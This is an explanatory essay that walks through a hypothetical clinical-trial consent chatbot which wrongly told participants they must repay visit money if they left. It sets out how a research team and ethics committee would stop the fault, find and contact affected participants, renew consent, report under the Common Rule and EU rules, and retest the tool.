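Suppose the arthritis patient has been in the trial for ten weeks when he tells the nurse that he would like to stop but can't afford to repay his visit money. In the transcript, she finds that the assistant told him before he signed that anyone who leaves early must repay everything. She had checked that reply and missed the error. The reply was wrong because someone had loaded another study's payment policy by mistake twelve weeks ago.

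#### Stop the fault

The nurse tells him at once that he owes nothing and can leave. She then switches off the assistant's answers about payment and leaving, and saves the transcript, the documents and the model settings before anyone repairs them.

Under the Common Rule, researchers may change an approved study without the committee's prior approval only to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. It's debatable whether a false answer about money counts as such a hazard. The committee should therefore approve the tool's off switch, and the procedure for using it, before the trial starts.

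#### Find everyone affected

A search for the word "repay" would miss replies such as "you'd need to return the money", so the team retrieves and reads every conversation in which the assistant used the wrong policy, along with any others that mention money or leaving. About 140 people have used the assistant in the 12 weeks. Suppose 22 of them received the false answer, of whom 14 have since signed, five have declined and three are still deciding.

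The FDA requires investigators to keep records showing that each participant in a drug trial consented before taking part. Neither that rule nor the Common Rule mentions chatbot transcripts, so the committee should require the team to keep them as a condition of approval. If the false answer came from a general chatbot on someone's phone, the team has no transcripts to search. It can only ask participants whether they have read anything elsewhere that worried or reassured them.

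#### Judge whether the error is material

The Common Rule doesn't say who should decide whether an error is material, but it should be someone other than the nurse, because she may be tempted to play down an error that she missed. The team should start with the Common Rule's reasonable-person standard and also consider what each participant said in the chat. If the assistant had given the wrong number of participants, the team could correct the record without ringing anyone. Here, the false answer could clearly keep people in the trial against their will. In doubtful cases, the team should treat the error as material, because an unnecessary phone call does little harm.

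#### Correct it and check understanding

The three undecided people can't sign until someone has spoken to them. The nurse rings the 14 participants first, starting with those whose next procedure is soonest. She tells each one what the assistant said, that it was false, and what the sheet says. She then asks them to explain in their own words what would happen if they left, and sends the correction in writing.

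The existing rules fit this step poorly. Where appropriate, the Common Rule requires researchers to tell participants that they will pass on significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue, but a corrected chatbot answer is not really a research finding. A better basis is the committee's power to require extra information when this would meaningfully protect participants. The EU's requirement to check understanding applies to the interview before consent and doesn't clearly cover a later correction.

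#### Offer renewed consent or withdrawal

Each of the 14 then chooses whether to continue. Those who stay can sign again, with a note describing the correction. American and European rules protect the right to leave without penalty, and the trial doctor helps anyone who leaves stop the drug safely. The Common Rule has no separate procedure for renewing consent after misinformation.

A new signature covers only what happens after it. If the assistant had told the man that no doctor would put a needle into his knee, and the doctor had already done it, signing afterwards would not make that procedure consensual. The team would owe him an explanation, an apology, care for any injury and information about how to complain or seek compensation.

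The EU regulation lets researchers keep using data "obtained based on informed consent" before a participant withdrew, but that permission may not apply if the consent was invalid from the start. In the repayment case, the man's original consent was sound, but it is less clear whether the team may use data from the weeks when he stayed only out of fear. The team should ask both him and the committee before using those data.

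The five people who declined deserve the correct answer too. The nurse can contact them once, if they have agreed to further contact, and make clear that she isn't asking them to reconsider.

#### Report it

Institutions under the Common Rule must have written procedures for promptly reporting to the committee and the government any unanticipated problem that involves risks to participants or others, and any serious or continuing failure to follow the rules. The Common Rule doesn't set a deadline in days.

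The word "unanticipated" could also create a loophole. Under federal guidance, a problem is unanticipated only if it was unexpected given the study's documents and participants. If the protocol warns that the assistant may hallucinate, a team might argue that it expected false answers and need not report them. A committee can prevent this by requiring teams to report every material error within, say, five working days.

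In an EU drug trial, the *sponsor* (the company or institution responsible for the trial) must report a serious breach of the regulation or the protocol within seven days of learning about it. A breach is serious if it is likely to significantly affect participants' safety or rights, or the reliability of the data. Telling 22 people that leaving the trial would cost them money arguably meets that test.

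#### Repair and retest

Deleting the wrong policy fixes the immediate fault, but the team also has to find out how it got into the collection. The committee reviews any change to the approved documents, instructions or model. Before switching the payment answers back on, the team adds to the test the questions that led to the 22 false answers, along with many rewordings of them. It then reruns the whole test, because new instructions about money could change replies about other subjects.

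The Common Rule requires approval of the changes but doesn't prescribe a retest, so the original approval should include the number of questions and the pass mark. If the assistant fails, the team can keep it running for other topics and have the nurse answer every question about payment.
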